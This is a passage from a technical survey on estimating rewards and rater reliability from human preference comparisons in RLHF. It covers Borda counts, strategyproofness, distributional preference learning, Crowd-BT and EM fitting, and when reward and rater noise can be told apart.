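The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the number it actually gets, which is $n$ times its Borda count. The function $f(t) = \sum_b \sigma(t - \hat r(b))$ is the same for every answer and increases with $t$. Since $f(\hat r(a)) = n\,BC(a)$, one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

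Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on rating tournament players. They also give a version for answers that appear with unequal frequency, which gives more weight to frequent answers as opponents.

Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example with three answers, in which every rater always picks the answer they like better:

| Share of raters | Reward of $a$ | Reward of $b$ | Reward of $c$ |
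|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Answer $a$ has by far the highest average reward and beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, but $b$ beats $c$ with 90%. The Borda counts are 0.57 for $a$, 0.60 for $b$ and 0.33 for $c$, so the reward model ranks $b$ first. With the reward of $c$ fixed at zero, the fitted rewards are about 1.03 for $a$ and 1.17 for $b$. The model predicts that 54% of raters will choose $b$ over $a$, but only 40% do.

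These votes are almost the same as in Xing's example, where the percentages were 60, 60 and 88, and the reward model produces the same ranking. In Xing's example that ranking is plainly a mistake, because everyone agreed that A was best and inattention hid how much better it was. Here it could be defended as a compromise, since 40% of raters think $a$ is the worst of the three.

An answer's Borda count equals its average percentile within each rater's own ranking, so it doesn't reflect how much people care. Raising $a$'s reward among its supporters from 10 to 1,000 would change nothing. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an assistant for college applicants, whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave it out, which slightly pleases the majority and badly hurts the few who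 need it. Averaging scores by regression would give weight to the strength of that need, but also to fanatics, which Siththaranjan and colleagues admit could be dangerous. In general, no method can recover the average reward from anonymous choices alone. However, the pooled order matches the order by average reward if the hidden context adds noise independently to each answer, with the same distribution for all of them.

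The outcome also depends on which other answers are in the pool. In the example, $a$ wins if $c$ is removed. It also wins, by 0.58 to 0.56, if $c$ stays and two near-copies of $b$ are added, because $b$ is then compared with $c$ less often. Language models often produce paraphrases, so the learned reward can depend on how often the model happened to phrase an answer in a particular way. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but someone has to decide which answers count as close.

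Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, $a$ wins both of its contests and comes first. But a 51% majority then counts as much as a unanimous vote.

### A reason to misreport

Supporters of $a$ could make it win by lying. Their answer loses to $b$ only because $b$ does so well against $c$. If supporters of $a$ who make up just over a tenth of all raters falsely claim to prefer $c$ to $b$, the Borda count of $b$ falls below that of $a$. The lie does not risk making $c$ win, since $c$ stays far behind. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known about this weakness of the Borda count.

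A contractor who sees a few dozen unrelated pairs has little chance of doing this, because it requires some idea of the rival answers and how other people will vote. An organised group giving feedback on a public chatbot has a better chance, and its members' false choices would look like ordinary error or unusual taste.

Knowing who made each choice doesn't remove the problem. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied methods that keep the raters' data apart and try to serve all of them. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, and they show that two existing methods fail this test. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case make the policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody actually cares about.

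With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best achievable average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive this bound from a classic result in voting theory that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options.

Their proposal gives up a little of both goals. It fits a reward to each rater separately, takes the median of the fitted parameters, and evaluates policies cautiously where the reward estimates are uncertain. One rater's exaggeration shifts a median much less than it shifts an average. The guarantees assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that a policy can adjust those features independently. The second assumption seems hard to satisfy for written answers because, for example, more detailed answers are usually longer.

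### Learning a spread instead of a number

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL) as a way to detect hidden context. The reward model outputs a probability distribution for each answer instead of a single reward. In the simpler version this is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the predicted chance that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

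where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, spreads probability over ten evenly spaced reward values. The spread is meant to describe variation between contexts, so it doesn't shrink to nothing as data accumulate.

To test the idea, they used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The hidden context is the instruction the rater followed. At first the reward models could predict it from the prompt, because the harmlessness half consisted mostly of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite objective. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human label 63% of the time when it used the original objective.

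They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. The jailbreak rate below is the share of pairs in which the harmful response got the higher score. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model's preference matches the human choice on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. The risk-averse versions score an answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution, so an answer that is excellent by one standard and terrible by the other gets a low score.

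| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, bell curve | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, bell curve, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

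The benefit comes entirely from risk aversion, since without it both DPL models did worse than the standard one. The best result, a drop from 47 bad pairs to 25, is a real improvement. The bell-curve version's drop from 47 to 38 is too small to rely on with 187 pairs. The researchers did not train a chatbot on any of these rewards, so this experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would hold for a chatbot optimized to produce high-scoring answers.

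DPL did detect the mixture of objectives. In the bell-curve version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in reward with helpfulness labels and 77% with harmlessness labels, but only 53% with both. However, differences between actual raters are less clear-cut than this artificial hidden context, which had two sharply opposed instructions and a language model supplying half the labels.

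A wide distribution, like a split vote, doesn't show its cause, because random clicking is also a form of hidden context. Risk aversion also doesn't always protect the people who need it. In the Pell Grant example, the low end of the distribution comes from the well-off majority, so a risk-averse assistant would still leave the grant out.

The 2023 experiment used a model that was small even for its time. Later methods surveyed by Halpern and colleagues learn several rewards, either one for each cluster of raters or a set whose combined choices reproduce the observed split. Unlike DPL, a set of rewards retains information about whether the people who like one answer also like another.

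### When the reward model is limited

The Borda count theorem assumes that each answer's reward can be set independently. A real reward model computes every reward from features of the text, so the rewards are linked, and this can break guarantees that the Borda count provides. If every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer's Borda count is at least as high. But Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward built as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank the preferred answer lower. As a crude example, suppose the reward depends only on length and raters mostly prefer longer answers. The fitted reward then rises with length, so it ranks a wrong answer of 110 words above a correct one of 100 words even if no rater does.

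Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the resulting misfit into two parts. Let $\phi$ be the features that the model extracts from a prompt and answer, and let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the pooled win rate averaged over all pairs that look identical through $\phi$. The loss in excess of a perfect forecast of the pooled choices is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big],$$

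where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability is from another. The first term, the embedding loss, comes from distinctions that the features miss. The second, the agreement cost, comes from win rates that no single reward can reproduce.

In their example, $y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$, and $y_3$ beats $y_1$, each two times out of three. Such a cycle can arise even if every rater has a consistent ranking. If the features are identical for $y_1$ and $y_3$, the model must give both the same reward, so it misses a real preference. Even with features that distinguish all three, no reward can fit the whole cycle.

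Dong and colleagues prove that richer features cannot increase a lower bound on the embedding loss and cannot reduce a lower bound on the agreement cost. They conclude that an intermediate level of detail may be best. But with unlimited data, finer features can't worsen the best achievable fit, because the model can still express any reward it could express with coarse ones. In their own example, the best reward under either set of features predicts an even split for every pair, so finer features move misfit from the embedding loss to the agreement cost without changing the total.

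In their experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total was still often lowest at an intermediate number of features and rose when more were added. By the argument above, the features themselves can't have caused that rise. It may have come from how the researchers fitted the reward or from the limits they placed on it.

The agreement cost also reflects more than disagreement. The careful rater and the random rater from the start of this discussion share one reward, but with three answers, the reward gaps implied by their pooled choices are inconsistent. The gap between the first and second answers plus the gap between the second and third doesn't equal the gap between the first and third.

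The size of the problem in practice depends on the data. Xing tested whether one score per chatbot could explain 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. Even the best scores left 4.2% of the variation in the results unexplained, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise ($p = 0.008$). Counting ties as half a win weakened the evidence to $p = 0.06$. After a rough correction for noise, the best scores lost only about 0.0013 bits per vote, so one score per chatbot fits these votes nearly as well as anything could. But each score averages over many prompts, and a single reward could fit individual answers to one contentious prompt much less well.

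## How do statistical models estimate reward and rater rationality together?

The pooled likelihood distorts the reward because it has no term for who made each choice. Latent-rationality models add one, but estimating it is circular. Developers could measure a rater's reliability by counting how often the rater chose the better answer, but that requires knowing the true rewards. To estimate the rewards well, they need to know which raters are reliable so that they can give those raters more weight. Developers therefore usually guess one, use the guess to improve their estimate of the other, and alternate until both estimates stop changing.

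The models differ mainly in how they describe rater mistakes. In some, a rater means to report one answer but reports the other, while in others the rater has trouble telling the two answers apart.

### Raters who report the wrong label

Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979, in a paper on estimating observers' error rates. They assumed that every item has one true label and that every observer reports it wrongly with fixed probabilities. Suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time choose $y_1$, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses $y_2$. If either answer was equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of $y_1$ are

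$$\frac{0.6^2 \times 0.1}{0.4^2 \times 0.9} = \frac{1}{4},$$

so $y_1$ has only a 20% chance of being better, even though it won the vote.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this method to comparisons of language-model answers, with ties as a third label. Each rater $j$ has a table of probabilities $C^{(j)}_{tk}$, the chance of reporting label $k$ when the true label is $t$. A rater who avoids committing, for instance, has a high chance of reporting a tie whatever the truth. The likelihood of all the labels on one pair is

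$$\sum_{t} \pi_t \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t,\,l_j},$$

where $l_j$ is rater $j$'s label and $\pi_t$ is how common the true label $t$ is in the data. Huang and colleagues train on the most probable label for each pair and drop the pairs where that label is a tie. They also give less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree, though by their formula an evenly split pair still keeps more than half the weight of a unanimous one.

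They argue that their scores don't unfairly penalise a rater who happened to judge many ambiguous pairs. This is only partly true, because the table gives a rater the same error rate on every pair with the same true label. If two other raters happen to agree on a nearly even pair, a rater who picks the other answer gets a lower score.

The bigger limitation is that Dawid and Skene's model has nothing to link one pair to another. If a pair has a single label, there is nothing to check that label against, and most pairs in preference datasets have few raters. Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013 for ranking items from crowdsourced comparisons, supplies the link by giving every item a Bradley–Terry score. The likelihood becomes

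$$P_j(y_1 \succ y_2) = q_j\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q_j)\,\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap and $q_j$ is the probability that rater $j$ reports the intended label. Raters who never judge the same pair can now check each other through the items they have in common. With language models, the reward network extends this to answers that merely resemble each other.

Christiano and colleagues' assumption that a rater answers at random 10% of the time is a special case of this formula, with $q$ equal to 0.95 for everybody. A rater who pays attention to a proportion $v$ of comparisons and guesses on the rest has $q = (1+v)/2$, so 80% correct reporting corresponds to paying attention 60% of the time. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) similarly describes raters as either fully committed or labeling at random. Guessing alone can't push $q$ below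 one half, which would require a rater to reverse labels systematically, for instance by misunderstanding which button means "better".

### One step of expectation–maximisation

In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the Crowd-BT likelihood to train language models directly from comparisons, as DPO does. They fit it by expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The expectation step calculates the probability that each label is correct, given the current reward and the rater's current reliability. The maximisation step refits the reward and the reliabilities using those probabilities as weights.

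Write $p$ for the probability that the current reward gives to the label a rater actually reported. The chance that this label is the one the rater intended is

$$w = \frac{p\,q}{p\,q + (1-p)(1-q)} .$$

Suppose a rater chooses an answer to which the reward model gives a probability of only 0.3. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, then $w = 0.27/0.34$, or 0.79, and the label is probably right. If the reliability is 0.6, then $w = 0.18/0.46$, or 0.39, and the label is probably wrong.

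To refit the reward, Cao and colleagues treat each comparison as a fraction $w$ of a vote for the reported answer and a fraction $1-w$ of a vote for the other one. The loss for one comparison is

$$-\,w\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-w)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

with $\Delta$ measured from the reported answer to the rejected one. Differentiating this shows that the label pulls the gap in its own favour with a force of $w - p$.

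| Reliability of the rater | Chance that the label is correct | Pull on the reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooling) | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

Cao and colleagues say that when $w$ approaches zero, the training signal from a noisy label reverses and points towards the true preference. The table shows that this happens only for raters with reliability below one half. For all other raters, $w$ is always greater than $p$, so a label that is probably wrong still moves the model slightly towards the labelled preference.

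The new reliability of a rater is the average of $w$ over the labels they gave. Suppose a rater gave three labels, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 under the current reward. A reliability that started at 0.9 moves to 0.92, and one that started at 0.6 moves to 0.73. Repeating the calculation with the rewards fixed would bring both to 1, because choices with probability 0.3 already happen sometimes under the Bradley–Terry model. If the first label had a probability of 0.02 instead, both would settle at about 0.61. Disagreeing with the current reward therefore lowers a rater's estimated reliability much more when the reward clearly favors one response than when the two are close.

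A full round of EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop at a local optimum. Recomputing reliabilities over a whole dataset after each small change to a language model would also be slow. Cao and colleagues therefore move each rater's reliability only part of the way towards the average from the current batch. If they moved it a tenth of the way, the rater's reliability of 0.6 would rise to 0.613 instead of 0.73.

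Repeating the reliability update provably recovers each rater's true $q$, provided that the reward model already predicts the noise-free preferences perfectly and that these are not all coin flips. The proof does not establish whether the reward model will reach those perfect predictions while the reliability estimates are still wrong.

RE-PO is also meant to work with other training losses. Cao and colleagues turn each loss into a probability by comparing the loss for a label with the loss for its opposite. For DPO, this recovers the Bradley–Terry model. For IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared error, the squared terms cancel and leave an ordinary logistic likelihood, so robust IPO is robust DPO with a different constant. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the new objective can differ from the original for losses like IPO's.

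### Raters with a scale of their own

The other approach is to give each rater their own rationality parameter and leave the rest of the Bradley–Terry model alone. In Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, each rater sees the true score of an item plus noise, and the noise is smaller for better raters. With Gumbel noise the likelihood is

$$P_j(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\beta_j \Delta).$$

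Because $\beta_j$ can be negative and its sign is estimated during fitting, the developer doesn't have to decide beforehand which raters are adversaries. GLAD, a 2009 method for labeling items, used positive and negative rater expertise in a similar way, but it didn't learn a reward.

Jin and colleagues argue that Crowd-BT doesn't extend easily to more than two items. This matters for RLHF, where raters may rank up to nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers has no clear "opposite label", whereas a noise level applies to any number of answers.

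*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* gives a gradient in which each choice moves the rater's parameter $\beta_j$ by an amount proportional to the reward gap between the two answers times the prediction error. If $\beta_j$ is currently 1 and the gap is 2, the model predicts that the rater will choose the better answer 88% of the time. Before multiplying by the step size, choosing the better answer raises $\beta_j$ by $2 \times 0.12 = 0.24$ and choosing the worse one lowers it by $2 \times 0.88 = 1.76$, so one mistake on this pair cancels about seven correct choices. With a gap of 0.1, the same mistake would lower $\beta_j$ by only 0.05.

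Jin and colleagues fit the scores and the rater parameters in turn by gradient descent. Their loss averages over each rater's comparisons first and then over raters, so someone with 10 comparisons counts as much as someone with 1,000. They prove that the estimates approach the truth quickly from a good starting point, up to a statistical error of order

$$\frac{n^2 \log(mn^2)}{mk}$$

for $n$ items and $m$ raters with $k$ comparisons each. This works well for ranking a few dozen items. But a typical preference dataset has only one comparison for every two answers, so the bound grows with the amount of data, and learning a separate score for every answer is hopeless.

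*Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) uses the same kind of likelihood to estimate ratios between raters' rationality parameters. If one rater chooses the better of two answers 95% of the time and another chooses it 73% of the time, their log-odds are about 3 and 1. The first rater's rationality parameter is therefore about three times the second's, whatever the reward gap between the answers. The method needs no calibration questions, but the raters must share one set of utilities.

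### Inattention and poor discrimination

Both likelihoods describe unreliable raters, and they can give the same choice probability for a single pair. For example, at a reward gap of 1, a rater who reports their preference correctly 80% of the time and a rater with a rationality parameter of 0.57 both choose the better answer 64% of the time. The two likelihoods give different probabilities when the gap changes.

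| Reward gap | 80% correct reporting | Rationality parameter 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The rater who reports correctly 80% of the time never does better than 80%, however obvious the answer, as we would expect from someone who sometimes clicks without reading. The other rater has trouble with small differences but hardly ever misses a large one, like a person judging an essay in their second language. A real rater could easily have both problems, and a model can include both parameters, though it would need more data to estimate them.

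The choice of model also affects how much damage a bad label does. Suppose a rater picks an answer that the reward model scores 1 lower than the alternative. The label pushes the reward gap in its favour with a gradient of 0.33 in the correctness-channel model and 0.36 in the scaled one. If the answer scores 4 lower, the gradients are 0.05 and 0.52. The correctness-channel model treats a very surprising label as a probable slip. The scaled model doesn't allow for slips, so fitting the label means changing the reward or lowering the estimate of the rater's rationality. Discounting the label is right if it was a stray click, but wrong if an expert found a serious error that the reward model missed.

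*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* compares the two approaches on a simulated walking task with five simulated raters, of whom two were reliable, two chose at random and one was reversed. The method with signed rationality parameters reached a score of about 950, while the correctness-channel version levelled off at about 850 and later dropped to around 700. However, the simulated raters followed the scaled formula, which gave the signed method an advantage. Its loss also included an extra weight that further reduced the influence of raters with parameters near zero. Without that weight, the signed method levelled off at about 550, well below the correctness-channel version. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the extra weight than for the scaled likelihood.

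### Rationality that depends on background or topic

A separate rationality parameter for each rater is hard to estimate from only a few comparisons, and it doesn't help with a rater who has just joined. A third group of models instead predicts rationality from information about the rater or the task.

The idea comes from research on consumer choice. Liu and colleagues trace their formula to a 2010 paper by Fiebig, Keane, Louviere and Wasi on the generalised multinomial logit model, which lets people differ in two ways. Under scale heterogeneity, some people follow the same utilities more consistently than others. Under coefficient heterogeneity, people care about different features of the options. Liu and colleagues use only scale heterogeneity, so raters in their model can be noisy or even reversed but can't have different priorities.

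Write $u$ for the information about a rater, such as age, education and experience with language models. Liu and colleagues set

$$\beta_\gamma(u) = \psi_0(u) + \gamma^\top \psi(u), \qquad r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y).$$

The functions $\psi_0$, $\psi$ and $\phi$ are known in advance, and $\gamma$ and $\theta$ are the weights to learn. For the reward, $\phi$ can be the output of a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. The term $\psi_0$ has no weight to learn and fixes the scale, which choices alone can't determine. The likelihood of a choice is the same scaled likelihood as before, with $\beta_\gamma(u)$ in place of $\beta_j$.

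For example, let $\beta = 1 + \gamma\psi$, where $\psi$ is 1 for people who have used a language model before and 0 for everyone else. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, experienced users have a rationality of 1.5 and the others have a rationality of 1. Thousands of raters can contribute to the estimate of $\gamma$. The drawback is that two people with the same profile always get the same rationality, even if one reads carefully and the other clicks at random. Raj found that background is a weak predictor of how individual PRISM participants score answers, which suggests that this drawback may be serious.

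Accounting only for raters' backgrounds also leaves out differences in what they are good at. In *The Expertise Problem* (2022), Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out that the reliability of feedback depends on who gave it and how specialised that person is in the relevant part of the task. The same programmer might judge code consistently but poetry erratically. In their experiments, they specified this expertise in advance instead of estimating it.

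Czempin and colleagues took the next step in 2025. According to *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, they learn a neural reward together with a coefficient $\beta_j(s)$ for each rater $j$ that can vary with the situation $s$:

$$P_j(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid s) = \sigma\big(\beta_j(s)\,\Delta\big).$$

The coefficients can't be negative, so the main setting has no reversed raters. The method also uses trusted validation labels to choose which version of the trained model to keep, so someone has to decide whom to trust before it starts.

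### Fitting reward and rationality in turn

Liu and colleagues give the most complete analysis of how to fit such a model. For comparison $i$, let $z_i$ be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. The loss over $n$ comparisons is

$$L(\theta,\gamma) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\big(\beta_\gamma(u_i)\,\theta^\top z_i\big).$$

If the rationality weights $\gamma$ are fixed, estimating the reward weights $\theta$ is an ordinary logistic regression, and the same holds for estimating $\gamma$ when $\theta$ is fixed. Each regression has a convex loss, with no local minima worse than the global one, so Liu and colleagues call the full loss biconvex.

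The loss is not convex in $\theta$ and $\gamma$ jointly. In a single comparison with one reward feature, where $z = 1$ and $\beta = 1+\gamma$, the values $\theta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ give $\beta\theta = 4$ and a loss of 0.02. The values $\theta = -2$ and $\gamma = -3$ give the same loss, but with the reward and the rater both reversed. Halfway between these points, $\theta$ is zero and the loss rises to 0.69. Depending on where it starts, an algorithm can therefore settle on the reversed solution.

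The algorithm takes a small step in $\theta$, then a small step in $\gamma$ using the new $\theta$, and repeats. With $p_i$ as the predicted probability of the choice that the rater made, the steps are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta_1}{n}\sum_i (1-p_i)\,\beta_\gamma(u_i)\,z_i, \qquad \gamma \leftarrow \gamma + \frac{\eta_2}{n}\sum_i (1-p_i)\,(\theta^\top z_i)\,\psi(u_i).$$

Each choice moves the reward in proportion to the rater's rationality, and moves the rationality in proportion to the reward gap. (Anyone implementing this should take the gradients from the paper's supplement, since the algorithm in the main text leaves out $\psi_0$.)

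Suppose an experienced user with an estimated rationality of 1.5 picks an answer whose estimated reward is 1 lower than the alternative's. With Liu and colleagues' step sizes of 0.1 and 0.08, and no other data in the batch, the estimated gap shrinks from 1 to 0.88 and the estimated rationality of all experienced users falls from 1.5 to about 1.44. The algorithm adjusts both estimates a little without determining whether the reward estimate or the rater was wrong, and later comparisons adjust them further.

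### When the fit converges

Liu and colleagues prove that the combined squared error after $T$ rounds is, with high probability, at most

$$\rho^T b^2 + \frac{c\,\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\rho)\,n},$$

where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1, $c$ is a constant, $b$ limits how far the starting point may be from the truth and $\delta$ controls how often the bound can fail. The first term is the error from stopping early. It shrinks by the same factor every round, and if $\rho$ were 0.9, it would fall to half a percent of its initial value in 50 rounds. The second term comes from having limited data, so more rounds can't remove it.

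The proof requires enough variety among both the raters and the answers. It also requires the algorithm to start near the true values, which a developer doesn't know. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the estimates still approached the true values when the algorithm started from random values between −1 and 1. This is encouraging, but the simulations had only five weights to learn, and a reward model can have thousands.

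The last condition is weak coupling between $\theta$ and $\gamma$. The coupling is strong when changing rationality has much the same effect as changing the reward. In the example above, a higher $\gamma$ makes experienced users more consistent, but larger rewards would too. If the two groups were really equally rational and we coded them as 1 and −1 instead, raising $\gamma$ would make one group more consistent and the other less consistent. No change to the reward can have that effect, so the coupling would be zero.

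The condition is strict. Roughly, the coupling must be less than a sixth of the smallest curvature that the loss is guaranteed to have in either set of weights. The example of the experienced users and the others fails this condition. With a reward gap of 1 on every pair, the coupling is 0.112 and the limit is at most 0.012. Yet this problem is easy to solve by estimating the reward from the people whose rationality is fixed at 1, and then estimating how much more consistent the experienced users are. The theorem's conditions guarantee that the algorithm works, but it may also work well outside them.

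Liu and colleagues suggest that in language-model applications a rater's background is independent of the answers being compared, which makes the variety condition easier to interpret. This independence holds if a company assigns answer pairs to raters at random, but not in PRISM, the dataset they use, because its participants wrote their own prompts.

### What estimating rationality costs

With enough data and enough rounds, the errors in $\theta$ and $\gamma$ follow a bell curve, and Liu and colleagues use this to put a confidence interval around each reward. The spread depends on the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls as a weight moves away from its best value. If the raters' rationality were known, the information about the reward weights would be the matrix $I_{\theta\theta}$. When it has to be estimated as well, the information drops to

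$$\tilde I = I_{\theta\theta} - I_{\theta\gamma}\,I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1}\,I_{\gamma\theta}.$$

The subtracted term is the part of the evidence that a change in rationality could explain equally well. The 95% interval for the reward of an answer with features $\phi$ is then

$$\hat\theta^\top\phi \;\pm\; 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{\phi^\top \tilde I^{-1}\phi}{n}},$$

with $\tilde I$ estimated from the data. Less information means a larger inverse and a wider interval. The matrix $I_{\theta\gamma}$ is the same coupling that appears in the convergence condition, so if it is zero, estimating rationality costs nothing in precision.

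For example, suppose 600 raters judge one pair each, the true reward gap is 1 for every pair, and half of the raters are experienced users with a rationality of 1.5.

| Method | Typical estimate of the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality known | 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.16 |
| Rationality estimated | 1.00 | 0.74 to 1.26 |
| Pooling | 1.23 | 1.04 to 1.42 |

The interval is 65% wider when the model estimates rationality, because the 300 experienced users no longer help estimate the size of the gap. Their consistency could be due to a larger gap or to a higher $\gamma$. Pooling gives a narrower interval, but it misses the true value. A wider interval that contains the true value is usually more useful, although here pooling gets only the scale wrong and would not change which answer ranks higher.

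Liu and colleagues checked their intervals on simulated data with three reward weights and two rationality weights, repeating the simulation 2,000 times. A correct 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of cases.

| Comparisons | Coverage, weights | Average interval length, weights | Coverage, rewards of four test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.958 | 2.55 | 0.917 to 0.943 |
| 400 | 0.948 | 1.64 | 0.922 to 0.923 |
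| 600 | 0.952 | 1.26 | 0.949 to 0.953 |

At 600 comparisons, coverage is about 0.95 for both the weights and the rewards, so the theory describes the uncertainty well. But the uncertainty is still large. None of the true weights is larger than 0.5, so an interval of length 1.26 usually contains both positive and negative values. The intervals for the test rewards are also wide enough, on average, to include zero.

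The simulation also made the method's task easier. The rationality function was $x + x^2/3 + x^3/2$, where $x$ is a random characteristic of the rater. This is negative whenever $x$ is, so half of the simulated raters tended to choose the worse answer, which would make pooling fail badly. But Liu and colleagues gave the algorithm the first term, $\psi_0 = x$, which has the right sign for every rater. With real people, the developer would not have a variable that separates the reversed raters from the rest.

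The intervals allow a cautious form of best-of-N selection, in which the system returns the answer with the highest lower limit rather than the highest estimated reward. If one answer has an estimated reward of 2.0 with a margin of 1.5 and another has 1.6 with a margin of 0.4, the cautious rule picks the second, because its lower limit is 1.2 and the first answer's is 0.5. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected loss from this rule, compared with always picking the truly best answer, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

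Another use is to test whether one answer is really better than another, and here their formula has a problem. They add the variances of the two rewards, on the grounds that different language models wrote the answers independently. But both rewards come from the same estimated weights, so their errors are linked. The variance of the gap should be

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\big(\phi_1-\phi_2\big)^\top \tilde I^{-1}\big(\phi_1-\phi_2\big).$$

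If two answers had identical features, their estimated gap would be zero with no uncertainty, yet adding the variances would still give a wide interval. The test will therefore tend to report a tie between similar answers even when the data could distinguish them.

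## Can the data tell reward apart from rater noise?

An algorithm that estimates reward and rationality together always returns some estimate, but other values may fit the data equally well. In the scaled model, a rater chooses $y_1$ with probability $\sigma(\beta_j\Delta)$, so choices depend on the rationality parameter and the reward gap only through their product. For any number $a$ other than zero,

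$$\frac{\beta_j}{a}\cdot a\Delta = \beta_j\Delta .$$

Multiplying every reward by $a$ and dividing every rationality parameter by $a$ leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. The three versions below make the same predictions for two raters who compare the same two answers.

| Version | Reward gap | Parameter of rater 1 | Parameter of rater 2 | Rater 1 chooses $y_1$ | Rater 2 chooses $y_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
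| Original | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Rewards doubled | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Signs reversed | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Doubling the rewards is mostly harmless. Best-of-N selection returns the same answer, and policy training behaves as if the penalty $\lambda$ were half as large, which a developer can correct by tuning $\lambda$. The scale matters more when developers add separately fitted rewards, because the sum depends on the arbitrary scale of each one.

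Reversing the signs is much worse, since best-of-N selection then returns the worst of the $N$ answers. If one answer's reward is 3 lower than another's, policy training with $\lambda = 1$ multiplies the odds of the worse answer over the better one by about 20. Yet the model predicts each rater's choices exactly as well as before, so a test on held-out choices that uses the raters' estimated parameters can't reveal the mistake. The correctness-channel model has the same problem, because replacing every $\Delta$ with $-\Delta$ and every $q_j$ with $1-q_j$ leaves its predictions unchanged.

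### Raters who share a comparison

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* gives conditions under which these are the only ambiguities. The theorem, for the paper's signed-parameter method TriTrust, has two conditions:

1. Draw a dot for every answer, and a line between two answers if a rater with a nonzero parameter has compared them. All the answers must be connected, directly or through others.
2. Draw a dot for every rater with a nonzero parameter, and a line between two raters if they have both judged the same pair and its two answers differ in reward. All these raters must be connected too.

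Under these conditions, if rewards $r'$ and parameters $\beta'_j$ give the same choice probabilities as $r$ and $\beta_j$, then for some constants $a \neq 0$ and $b$,

$$r' = a\,r + b, \qquad \beta'_j = \beta_j/a .$$

The proof starts with one rater, $j$. If both versions predict the same choices for this rater, then $\beta_j\Delta = \beta'_j\Delta'$ on every pair the rater judged, so each new gap is the old one times $a_j = \beta_j/\beta'_j$. Two raters who judged the same pair must have the same factor if the pair's gap isn't zero, because the new gap equals the old one times either rater's factor. The second condition extends this equality to all the raters. Adding up the gaps along a path of compared answers then gives the formula for the rewards.

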